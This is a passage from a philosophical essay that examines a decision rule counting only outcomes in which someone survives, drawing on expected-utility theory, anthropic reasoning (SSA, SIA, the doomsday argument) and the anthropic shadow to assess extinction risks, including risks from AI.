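Suppose heads is again worth 0, but on tails she can choose between K and certain survival worth 90. Before the toss, the plan to take the 90 scores 0.5 × 90 = 45 and the plan to take K scores 9.1, so she plans to take the 90. If the coin lands tails, K then scores 100, so she takes it and accepts a 90% chance of extinction that she had planned to avoid.

The rule treats extinction as if it were worth the average of the surviving outcomes, and that average changes when the coin lands. Before the toss, the best plan scores 45. If she valued extinction at 45, K would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5, much less than 90. After tails, the best available option scores 100, and if she values extinction at 100, K is also worth 100. The value she implicitly gives to everyone's death has more than doubled, although she has learned nothing new about what extinction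 is like.

O'Brien's doubt about what consistency requires after an instant death does not help her here, because nobody has died when she changes her mind.

A trader could exploit her. Suppose she starts with K on tails, and the trader offers to replace it with the sure 90 for a fee of one point, payable only on tails. She accepts, because this raises her score from 9.1 to 44.5. If the coin lands tails, he offers to swap K back for another point. She accepts again, because K minus two points scores 98, while keeping the sure 90 minus the first fee scores 89. She ends up with the gamble she started with, less two points. A trader would be unwise to try this with real extinction, because he would probably die too, but her choices are just as wasteful if nobody exploits them.

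*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) describes a result by the economist Peter Hammond. Under some mild conditions, a person must satisfy the independence axiom if she always follows her plans (dynamic consistency) and always bases her choices only on what can still happen (consequentialism). Anyone who violates independence therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements.

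*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that rejects the axiom, argues that such a person can still avoid exploitation in two ways. One is "resolute choice", which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. A resolute person chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so she would take the 90 on tails and refuse the trader's second offer.

The other is "sophisticated choice", in which a person predicts what she will want later and plans around it. Before the toss, she knows that on tails she will choose K if she can. So she prefers a sure 19 on tails to a free choice between K and a sure 90, because her plan scores 9.5 with the 19 and 9.1 with the free choice. This protects her from the trader, but she gives up 71 points just to stop herself from choosing K.

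Resolute choice gives better results, and the economist Mark Machina has offered a reason for it. Gul and Lantto report his view that a risk can reasonably still affect a person after it has passed, even if it did not come about, because she has borne it.

But this reason is hard to reconcile with the argument from branching, according to which she should consider only her successors' experiences. After tails, the people in the heads branches are not her successors, so by that argument she should ignore them and take K. To keep to her plan, she would have to give weight to people she cannot become, and then she could no longer dismiss the deadly branches merely because she will not find herself in them.

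### Weighted utility

Economists have theories that violate the independence axiom deliberately. Their main motive is a pattern of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a common version, people choose between:

- A, a certain million euros;
- B, an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Most take A. They then choose between:

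- C, an 11% chance of one million and otherwise nothing;
- D, a 10% chance of five million and otherwise nothing.

Most people choose D. Replacing an 89% chance of one million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

Chew (1983), in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean with Applications*, developed a theory that permits these choices, known as weighted utility. It gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility U. HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* gives the formula as one sum divided by another, which can be written as

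score = (sum of P × w × U) ÷ (sum of P × w)

Weighting every outcome equally gives ordinary expected utility. Giving outcomes with survivors a weight of one and extinction a weight of zero gives the survivors-only formula.

However, Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, require every weight to be positive. The survivors-only rule is therefore a limiting case that lies just outside the theory. To see how much this matters, suppose survival is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, and compare a 10% chance of survival with a chance of one in a million:

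| Weight on extinction | Score at 10% survival | Score at one-in-a-million survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary expected utility) | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 91.7 | 0.01 |
| 0 (survivors-only rule) | 100 | 100 |

Someone who gives outcomes that no one survives a weight of 0.01 is very tolerant of a 90% risk of them, but she still finds a one-in-a-million chance of survival almost worthless. She is indifferent between that chance and certain safety only if the weight is exactly zero.

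The theory can also explain Allais's choices, but it does so by giving extra weight to the worst outcome, whereas the survivors-only rule gives extinction no weight. Suppose getting nothing is worth 0, one million is worth 100 and five million is worth 150. If every outcome has a weight of one, B beats A by 104 to 100. If getting nothing has a weight of six instead, B falls to about 99, so A is now better, while D still beats C by 2.7 to 2.0.

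Some philosophers and economists defend violations like Allais's as rational. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that A offers a guaranteed million and C does not, so a person who looks at her whole situation can have a good reason to be cautious in the first choice and bolder in the second. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, say expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, and they defend a version of weighted utility.

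Others defend the axiom. Jacob Marschak and Leonard Savage replied to Allais that expected utility is a theory of how people should choose, and that people would correct their choices if someone showed them the contradiction. According to the HET Website, experiments designed to allow for this criticism still cast doubt on their reply. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that rationality requires independence because people who violate it can be exploited, and tries to answer the objection that they could avoid this through foresight or by sticking to a plan.

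Williamson and Bottomley keep part of independence, a weaker principle called betweenness. Under this principle, someone who is indifferent between two gambles must also be indifferent to having one of them picked at random. The survivors-only rule satisfies betweenness for L and K. A coin toss between them gives a 55% chance of survival, and survival is always worth 100, so the coin toss also scores 100.

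Gul and Lantto show why betweenness is useful for plans. In their example, a commuter thinks two plans are equally good: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should then be just as good. If this condition always holds, she can decide what to do in each kind of weather separately. They prove that the condition is equivalent to betweenness for a person who keeps to her plans, has continuous preferences, and always prefers better odds of better outcomes.

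If extinction counts as worse than survival, the survivors-only rule fails both of these conditions. It gives K the same score as L, even though K has worse odds. It also violates continuity, which requires that some mixture of a good outcome and a bad one be worse than an outcome ranked between them. Under the rule, L scores 100 at any chance of extinction short of certainty, so no mixture of 100 and extinction is worse than a sure 50. A defender could refuse to rank extinction against survival, but would then violate completeness, which says that a person can compare any two options.

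So the defence of weighted utility helps the rule only a little. It gives reasons to doubt that every violation of independence is irrational, but its advocates don't need to set any weight at zero. Someone who wants to set a weight at zero still has to rely on the arguments from branching or from the absence of victims.

### Running out of branches

A commenter on Miller and Turchin's essay imagines a person who lives by the rule. Someone offers her a small benefit for tossing a quantum coin, and if it lands tails, she will be killed in her sleep. She accepts because she expects to wake up with the benefit. Other people have a reason to keep making such offers, because she does not care what happens to her possessions in the branches where she is dead.

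If each toss adds one point to a life worth 100, her score after 100 tosses is 200, but the branches in which she is still alive have a total weight of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Someone who counted the deadly branches as worth zero would have refused the first toss, because it lowers the expected value of her future from 100 to 50.5. The commenter concludes that almost nobody would meet a person who follows the rule, and that such people would almost never meet each other.

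Turchin agrees that the rule is a bad policy to recommend, since someone who followed it would soon end up in an empty world. But he sees no problem in a further decline in the weight of each of his successors, since branching constantly reduces it anyway. He also points to Almond's civilisation-level version, in which no survivor ends up alone. He thinks quantum immortality makes sense from the first-person perspective but not the third-person one.

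Turchin's comparison with ordinary branching overlooks the total weight of a person's successors. Ordinary branching divides her weight among them without losing any, but ten deadly coin tosses leave only one successor, with 1/1,024 of her original weight. Anyone who cares about all her successors therefore has a reason to refuse the deadly tosses, even though, as Turchin could say, the survivor cannot feel the difference.

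An immortalist can answer, as O'Brien does, that she never aimed to survive in as many branches as possible. The small number of people like her does not prove her wrong either, because beliefs can die out for reasons unrelated to their truth.

The answer is weaker for a government. Suppose it used the rule to approve twenty AI projects in turn, each with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have about a 12% chance of surviving all twenty, but each approval would look sensible as long as the survivors gained something. Almond's version would spare the survivors from loneliness but would not improve those odds. If there is only one world, the 12% is the chance that anyone is left at the end.

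### Computing by survival

In *Computational Complexity and the Anthropic Principle*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers what else would follow if people could count only the branches where they survive. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. He explains that a problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in this class are called NP-complete.

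A standard example is a logical formula with many variables, each of which can be true or false. The task is to decide whether some combination of values makes the formula true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all, though cleverer methods can solve many such formulas much faster.

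Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* describes a "foolproof" shortcut for solving a formula. The user guesses a solution at random, checks it, and dies if it is wrong, so anyone still alive afterwards has a correct answer. If many worlds is true and the guess depends on a quantum event, there is always a survivor when the formula has a solution.

If the formula has no solution, every guess kills the user, so Aaronson adds a tiny chance that the procedure does nothing (2^−200 for 100 variables). When a solution exists, surviving by guessing it is at least about 2^100 times more likely than surviving because the procedure did nothing. So a survivor who finds that the procedure did nothing can be almost certain that there is no solution.

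Aaronson calls this "anthropic computing", meaning any computing in which the user's own existence may depend on the result. Computer scientists call the underlying operation postselection. It consists of discarding every run that did not give a desired result and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The survivors-only rule does the same with possible futures. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, Aaronson shows that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve a class of problems called PP, which is thought to be harder than NP. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible combinations of true and false values of its variables.

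He finds this suspicious. Physicists use principles such as the impossibility of perpetual motion to rule out proposed theories, and he suggests using the difficulty of NP-complete problems in the same way. On that assumption, he concludes that no valid anthropic principle can let people condition on their own existence however they like.

A defender can reply that the deadly procedure breaks no physical law. The branch with the right answer has a weight of 2^−100, the same as if the user had guessed with no threat to her life. Everyone else almost certainly sees a wrong guess and a dead user. Aaronson also admits that the difficulty of NP-complete problems is a conjecture, which a purely mathematical discovery could overturn.

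But this reply does not resolve the conflict with what an immortalist expects. One of Aaronson's precise versions of the conjecture is about how long it takes to get an answer "as experienced by you", with a probability of at least two thirds. If the user should be certain of finding herself in the successful branch, then by her own reckoning she can solve these problems quickly. So she has to either reject that version of the conjecture or agree with mortalists that the relevant probability is the branch's weight.

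The reliability of the killing device limits what she could gain in practice. Another commenter on Miller and Turchin's essay points out that people might survive deadly experiments because the method of killing fails. Turchin replies that people in the essay's own thought experiment have a 1-in-128 chance of surviving by luck, which is much more likely than a failure. But with 100 variables and a device that fails once in a billion times, a survivor is about 10^21 times more likely to have a wrong answer and a broken device than a correct answer. At that failure rate, the method would be useful for at most about 30 variables. These have only about a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can check.

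## Whether anthropic probability supports the rule

A person who solves hard problems by guessing, when a wrong guess is fatal, expects to find herself in the branch where she guessed right. To justify that expectation using probability, she needs a theory that assigns zero probability, before she acts, to a future without observers. The natural place to look is anthropic reasoning, which deals with what people can infer from their own existence. Its two main theories, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), disagree about much else, but neither assigns zero probability to such a future before she acts.

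### SSA and SIA

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) explains both theories with a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two identical people on tails. Suppose the first person is always in room 1 and any second person is in room 2. Each wakes up knowing the set-up but not her room number.

Under SSA, she gives each possible world its ordinary probability and then treats herself as a random pick from her "reference class", the observers who actually exist in that world and whom she counts as relevantly like herself. Heads and tails therefore each have a probability of 1/2, with the probability of tails split into 1/4 for each room. If she then learns that she is in room 1, the probability of heads rises to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3.

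Under SIA, she treats herself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist. She could be in any of three equally likely positions, one on heads and two on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If she learns that she is in room 1, two equally likely positions remain, and the probability of heads rises to 1/2.

### Being alive now and being alive later

A person's existence can rule out a possibility. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. If that smaller number is zero, anyone who exists can be certain, on both SSA and SIA, that the coin landed tails. But if heads creates one person, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2, while SIA gives it about one in ten billion. Olum thinks the jump from zero to 1/2 counts against SSA.

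But extinction next year does not stop anyone from existing today. Suppose a machine creates one woman whichever way the coin lands, and kills her at midnight if it landed heads. At noon she exists in either case, so both theories give heads a probability of 1/2. She can rule out heads only if she is still alive after midnight. Ruling it out at noon would be what Papineau calls premature renormalization.

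The case for the rule is weaker if we count moments of experience instead of people. *Forecast for the Next Eon* describes a "strong" version of SSA, in which a person treats her present moment as a random pick from all moments that any observer experiences. Suppose the woman will live for one day on heads and two on tails. If she knows that this is her first day, strong SSA gives heads a probability of 2/3, because the first day is all of the shorter life but only half of the longer one. If she used SIA to count days, she would get 1/2.

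SSA and SIA are rules for reasoning from the fact that a person exists in her present position. They don't determine which experience she will have next, which is what believers in quantum immortality ask about. She therefore still needs the separate argument from branching to justify leaving out the future in which she dies.

### The doomsday argument

The best-known application of SSA is the "doomsday argument", which makes extinction look more likely than it otherwise would. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the argument, and Bostrom (2001) identifies SSA as the premise behind it in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*.

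Suppose there are only two equally likely possibilities. Either humanity dies out early, after 200 billion people have lived, or it lasts much longer and 200 trillion people live. Someone born today is roughly the 100 billionth human. Under SSA, her chance of having exactly that birth rank is one in 200 billion if humanity dies out early and one in 200 trillion if it does not. Her rank is therefore a thousand times more likely if humanity dies out early, so the probability of early extinction rises from 1/2 to 1,000/1,001.

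Under SIA, she first favours the long future by a thousand to one, because it contains a thousand times as many people she could be. This exactly cancels the effect of her birth rank.

| | Early extinction | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| SSA, after allowing for birth rank | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| SIA, before allowing for birth rank | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| SIA, after allowing for birth rank | 50% | 50% |

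If the prior probability of early extinction had been 10%, SSA would have raised it to about 99.1% and SIA would have left it at 10%, so neither gives a reason to dismiss the danger.

The philosopher Schwarz applies the argument to a device that, once switched on, will either destroy humanity or guarantee its survival for millions of years. It will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, but nobody has been able to measure that digit. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the digit is even and uses SSA ends up almost certain that it is. Schwarz finds this conclusion unreasonable, but if it is right, that person has a very strong reason not to switch the device on.

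### Disputes about the two assumptions

Olum defends SIA with two experiments in which an experimenter tosses a coin and puts people from a large pool of volunteers in numbered rooms, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. In the first, the experimenter chooses everyone at random. A volunteer who is put in a room should then think tails much more likely, but return to even odds if she learns that her room number is ten or lower. In the second, the experimenter has promised one particular volunteer a place. That volunteer learns nothing about the coin from being in a room, so learning that her number is ten or lower should make her 99% confident of heads.

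Olum thinks real life resembles the random experiment. A promise of this kind can apply to only a few of the people in the rooms, but everyone who exists can reason from her own existence in the same way. He says that to apply SSA to herself, a person would have to think she was bound to exist however the coin landed. But even the volunteer with a promised place starts at 50%, because the promise only guarantees that she will be in a room to begin with.

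SSA also seems to give people strange powers. In a case that Olum takes from Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would cause great destruction but leave survivors. People resolve to colonise space if it explodes and not otherwise. If 200 trillion people would ever live with colonisation and 200 billion without it, SSA reduces the probability of the explosion from 90% to about 0.9%. The resolution would appear to protect them even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet arrived. Olum calls this ridiculous, while Bostrom thinks it is less bad than it seems.

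According to *The Noonday Argument* (2021), strong SSA has the even odder consequence that a person should become about 3 × 10^17 times more confident that her present moment of experience is the only one there is.

SIA has its own well-known problem, the "presumptuous philosopher". In this thought experiment, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, because the larger universe is a trillion trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reject Olum's defence of SIA but do not think this commits them to the doomsday argument. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* goes further and argues that treating oneself as a random sample is incoherent. If so, people are left with the ordinary probability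 of extinction, which is also above zero.

Another problem is that SSA's results depend on the choice of reference class. In Olum's example, God flips a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. Under SSA, a human's confidence in heads depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though she knows she is human. The same problem arises with AI. If conscious AIs belong to the reference class, a future in which trillions of them replace humanity contains many observers, so SSA lowers its probability, even though humans die out early.

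### If other civilisations exist

The doomsday argument changes if both the short and the long future are real. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, imagines a prison with one block of two cells and another of six. A prisoner in cell 2 is equally likely to be in either block, because each block has one such cell. But if a warden picks a block at random, then a random prisoner from that block, and gets someone from cell 2, there is a 75% chance that he picked the small block. Garisto thinks the doomsday argument wrongly treats a person as if someone had first picked her world and then picked her from it.

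In a branching or infinite universe, the prisoner is a better model than the warden's pick. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the universe probably contains infinitely many civilisations like ours, with every possible lifespan. Long-lived civilisations contain more people, and allowing for this cancels the doomsday effect for our own civilisation, even under SSA.

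The effect remains for a fact that all civilisations share, such as how hard alignment is. Suppose half of all civilisations survive AI if alignment is easy, but only one in a thousand survives if it is hard. Survivors reach 200 trillion people and the rest stop at 200 billion. The average civilisation then has about 100 trillion people if alignment is easy and 400 billion if it is hard. A person picked at random from all of them is about 250 times more likely to be the 100 billionth in her civilisation if alignment is hard. Under SSA, a 50% probability that alignment is hard therefore rises to 99.6%, and our own chance of a long future falls from about 25% to 0.3%. Knobe and colleagues call this kind of conclusion a "universal doomsday".

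SIA cancels this effect too if the number of civilisations is the same on both hypotheses. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, instead separates the total number of observers from how they are divided among civilisations. For a given total, there must be more civilisations if each is smaller, so more people have a birth rank like ours. SIA then does not remove the doomsday effect. Simpson estimates a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. His result depends on an assumption about how civilisations fill the universe, which nobody can yet check.

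### Choosing a policy

Armstrong tries to avoid these disputes by asking what people should do, without first settling which anthropic probabilities are correct. In his anthropic decision theory, a person uses the ordinary probability of each world and picks the policy she would want everyone in her position to follow. She takes into account that identical people will make the same choice.

Suppose the machine that creates one person on heads and two on tails offers each of them a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If they all buy at price x, the one person on heads loses x and each of the two on tails gains 1 − x. Someone who cares about the total gain values this policy at

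½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

and so wants everyone to buy at any price below 67p. Someone who cares about the average gain in each world values it at

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and would pay no more than 50p. The first bets like a believer in SIA and the second like a believer in SSA, but they agree about the probability of each world.

A puzzle by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky shows why a person might choose a policy in advance. Twenty copies of her wake up in coloured rooms. Either 18 rooms are green and two are red, or the reverse, depending on an unknown binary digit of pi. Yudkowsky asks the copies in green rooms whether he should give $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one, and he does so only if they all agree.

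A copy in a green room should be 90% confident that most rooms are green. She cares about all the copies, so she calculates an expected gain of 0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = $5.60 and says yes. But before the experiment, the policy of saying yes has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20, so she would want her copies to refuse. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build decision-makers that stick to the policy that was best at the start, an approach called "updateless" choice.

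The puzzle arises even without copies. If twenty strangers each draw a marble from a bucket that is either mostly green or mostly red, the numbers are the same, and a stranger with a green marble is right to be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. But only the people with green marbles are asked whether to take the bet, and the people with red ones bear the losses. A gamble with extinction is an extreme case, because only survivors can give an opinion. A policy chosen beforehand has to account for the outcomes that no one survives.

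*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to updateless choice. It argues that SIA and some forms of SSA are justified in their own right as theories of belief, and that people shouldn't choose their beliefs to suit a theory of decision. This objection doesn't help the survivors-only rule, because those beliefs still include the chance of extinction. Someone who doesn't care about extinction can't assign it a lower probability for that reason. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) looks for anthropic beliefs that would lead people to the best policy, and it requires those beliefs to be independent of what people value.

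### Total and average value

A person who uses Armstrong's theory still has to decide how to value worlds with different numbers of people. Armstrong returns to the doomsday argument to show how much this matters. Suppose one coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability occurs. Someone who cares about total value is indifferent between them. Someone who cares about average value prefers the second, because £1 raises the average more when fewer people share it. If humanity is equally likely to total 200 billion people (doom) or 200 trillion (survival), the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her. She therefore bets as if doom were nearly certain, although she thinks its probability is only 50%.

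This kind of average gives extra importance to what happens in worlds that end early, which is the opposite of the survivors-only rule. Pooling people across all possible outcomes before averaging comes much closer to the rule, as with the average of people born after the decision. The pool can also include everyone who ever lives, with each world counted by its probability or branch weight:

(sum of P × n × u) ÷ (sum of P × n)

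Here n is the number of observers in a world and u is their average well-being. This is the weighted-utility formula with n as the weight, so a world that never had any observers has no effect on the result.

A world that ends in extinction still contains observers, because people lived in it beforehand. Suppose a safe act leads to 200 trillion people with an average well-being of 100. A risky act has a 10% chance of leading to the same number of people with an average of 101. It has a 90% chance of killing everyone, in which case the only people who ever live are the 100 billion born so far, with an average of 50.

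| What the chooser cares about | Safe act | Risky act | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being (in trillions) | 20,000 | 2,025 | Safe |
| Average in each world | 100 | 55.1 | Safe |
| Average over the whole pool | 100 | 100.8 | Risky |

The survivors-only rule gives a score of 101, and the pooled average is nearly the same because the people in the long future greatly outnumber everyone in the doomed branches. If the chance of survival falls to one in a million, the people in the long future no longer greatly outnumber the others, so the pooled average drops to about 50 and favours the safe act, while the survivors-only score is still 101. The two scores match exactly only if the pool leaves out everyone born before the catastrophe and every surviving world has the same number of people.

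### Objections to averaging across worlds

Some people find averages attractive because the universe may be so large. *Ethics in Many Worlds* quotes Yudkowsky's view that there is less need to create as many people as possible if plenty already exist elsewhere. The essay does not accept this as a good reason to prefer averages.

A very large universe also undermines the match with the survivors-only rule. The pool in the example contains only the worlds that could follow from the choice. A pool of all observers in many worlds would also include the far larger number in branches that split off long ago, whom the choice cannot affect. If their average well-being is a, adding a person with well-being u to such a large pool changes the average in proportion to u − a. Losing her therefore has the same effect on the average as replacing her with someone whose well-being is a.

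The risky act wins only if a, the average well-being of strangers elsewhere, is above about 99.9. In the original comparison, an ordinary expected-utility chooser would take the risk only if she valued extinction at about 99.9 or more. Averaging over everyone therefore amounts to giving extinction a fixed value of a. If the strangers live much worse lives than our descendants would, extinction is a great loss. Armstrong finds a similar effect with his coupons. As the unaffected population grows, the price an average-minded buyer will pay rises from 50p towards the 67p a total-minded buyer would pay.

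It is hard to see why the decision should depend on aliens who will never have any contact with us. Olum makes this complaint about SSA, which can make our prospects of survival depend on whether such aliens exist. Averaging makes the value of our choices depend on them too, since learning that they were very happy could turn a terrible gamble into a good one.

Adding suffering can also raise the average. If everyone in the pool is in agony at −100, creating a billion more people in agony at −90 raises it. Someone who wants to ignore extinction because it contains no suffering is unlikely to accept a view on which creating more suffering is better.

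If the number of observers is infinite, nothing that happens on Earth can change average or total happiness. Knobe and colleagues suggest that an act can still be right if it makes a finite group of people happier and affects nobody else. If infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours survived elsewhere, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact on Earth would matter less to someone whose only worry was that nothing like humanity would exist anywhere. Knobe and colleagues think these copies should make no difference to someone who cares about the particular people now on Earth.

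## What surviving so far shows about the danger

Life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years without an event deadly enough to end it. If one had happened, nobody would be here to ask how rare such events are, so anyone who looks back will find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Some researchers conclude that the past makes lethal dangers look smaller than they are, and they call the part of history that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow".

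The survivors-only rule ignores extinction because only survivors can observe the outcome. The shadow starts from the same fact, but someone who believes in it thinks extinction is more likely than it seems, and so has a reason to be more careful.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that scientists who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from traces on Earth will get a figure that is too low. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in the past. P is the chance that it happened, and Q is the chance that humanity would survive it. Given that people exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

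PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1/11. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, for example, a supervolcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. That would leave 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in 11, had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, one half, is 5.5 times as high.

In general, the correction is (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater, so the absence of such a crater does not show that these asteroids are rare.

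The correction matters only for dangers that people estimate mainly from Earth's past. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly, and they know enough about the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate the risk from a passing star or black hole. The risk from supervolcanoes is harder to check this way. One supervolcano, Toba, erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced the human population to around a thousand.

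Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the effect is modest in most plausible cases. It would shorten the time Earth can be expected to stay habitable by a factor of ten to a hundred, still leaving at least millions of years. He worries more about what he calls anthropic fragility. If life has survived by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

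### A bound from the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept that survival alone proves very little. They say Earth's survival does not even seem to rule out that a typical region of space becomes sterile every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky. They therefore look for evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival.

The other planets provide some evidence about how likely a planet-destroying disaster is. If Mercury or Neptune had collapsed into a black hole, people on Earth would have survived and could detect the black hole from the orbits of the remaining planets. None has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. This evidence doesn't cover vacuum decay, because nobody could see it destroy another planet before it destroyed Earth.

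The estimate for vacuum decay uses the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions would stay intact for that long, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. The calculation multiplies an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region is still intact at time t if catastrophes come once every τ years on average. After rescaling, the product is the distribution of formation dates observers should expect.

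A formation date as late as Earth's would have a 5% chance if τ, the average time between catastrophes, were 2.5 billion years, a 1% chance if it were 1.6 billion and a 0.1% chance if it were 1.1 billion. The paper therefore concludes, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Cosmic rays already produce any collisions through which particle accelerators could cause a catastrophe, and do so at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. This limits the risk from accelerators to about one in a trillion per year.

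The paper's list of dangers includes a hostile race of robots that colonises space. The bound covers robots that arrive from elsewhere, because their arrival would not depend on human activity. It does not cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a certain technology, so it puts no limit on the danger from AI that humans build.

### The case against a shadow

The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is ordinary evidence and needs no correction, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. It does not matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

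He illustrates this with Sarah, who fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which tells her almost nothing about smaller ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

People who believe in the shadow compare humanity to Sarah in the first case. Thomas thinks the second case is closer, because people existing so late in Earth's history is evidence that deadly events are rare. His own model follows a long series of generations, with the same chance of an eruption before each one. The effect also appears when exactly one eruption occurs in 11 periods and people survive it. With Q again at 0.1, we can compare 100,000 planets where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with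 100,000 where it is 1/11.

| | Chance of 1/2 | Chance of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | 39,104 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Among inhabited planets, 39% of the dangerous kind have a record of one eruption, compared with 10% of the safer kind. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But a planet of the safer kind is about 280 times as likely to be still inhabited. Together, the two effects favour the safer kind by about 72 to one. Counting eruptions and ignoring deaths gives exactly the same ratio, because a single eruption is equally deadly on both kinds of planet. The observed rate, one in 11, is therefore a fair estimate of the true one.

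The number 5.5 is still the correct answer to a different question. If people already knew that the chance of an eruption was 1/2, they should expect to find far fewer eruptions in their past than that chance suggests. But they don't know the chance and want to work it out from the eruptions they find.

Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies Earth's record. She would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she could have observed such an eruption. She can estimate the danger from the number of eruptions, just as she could estimate a coin's bias from the number of heads. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither can learn anything about volcanoes from that difference, so they should reach the same estimate.

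The argument also applies to how long humanity has lasted. Thomas discusses a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which found that 200,000 years of human survival support a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. The study then corrected for the possibility that humans needed a long time to become able to study their past. In the extreme case where they needed the full 200,000 years, the correction would remove all of this evidence for the lower risk. But correcting this way means taking for granted that humans survived long enough to study their past, and their survival makes a low risk likely.

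If this is right, we don't need Earth's formation date to estimate the risk of vacuum decay either. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old. If decay reached a typical region once every two billion years on average, our region would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting this long.

### The supervolcano numbers

In the discussion of Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, which shares its title with the paper, trammell used an example to show that the argument does not depend on SIA. In the simplest version, the world lasts at most two years, with one observer each year. A supervolcano may kill everyone at the end of the first year. The chance of this is either 1/2 or 1/10, each equally likely at the start.

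An observer finds herself in year two. Ordinary reasoning gives the higher risk a probability of

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 5/14

or about 36%. SIA gives the same answer, because it compares the expected number of observers in year two on each hypothesis, 0.5 and 0.9. SSA also gives 5/14. Under SSA, the chance of being the observer in year two is half the chance that there is a year two, which is 1/4 on the dangerous hypothesis and 9/20 on the safer one. The halving affects both equally and cancels. If a complete anthropic shadow existed, surviving the first year would tell her nothing and the probability would stay at 50%.

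The two theories differ if a third year is possible. After a year of survival, the probability of high risk is still 36% under SIA but about 40% under SSA. Trammell attributes the gap to the doomsday argument. Even under SSA, though, surviving the year lowers the probability of high risk.

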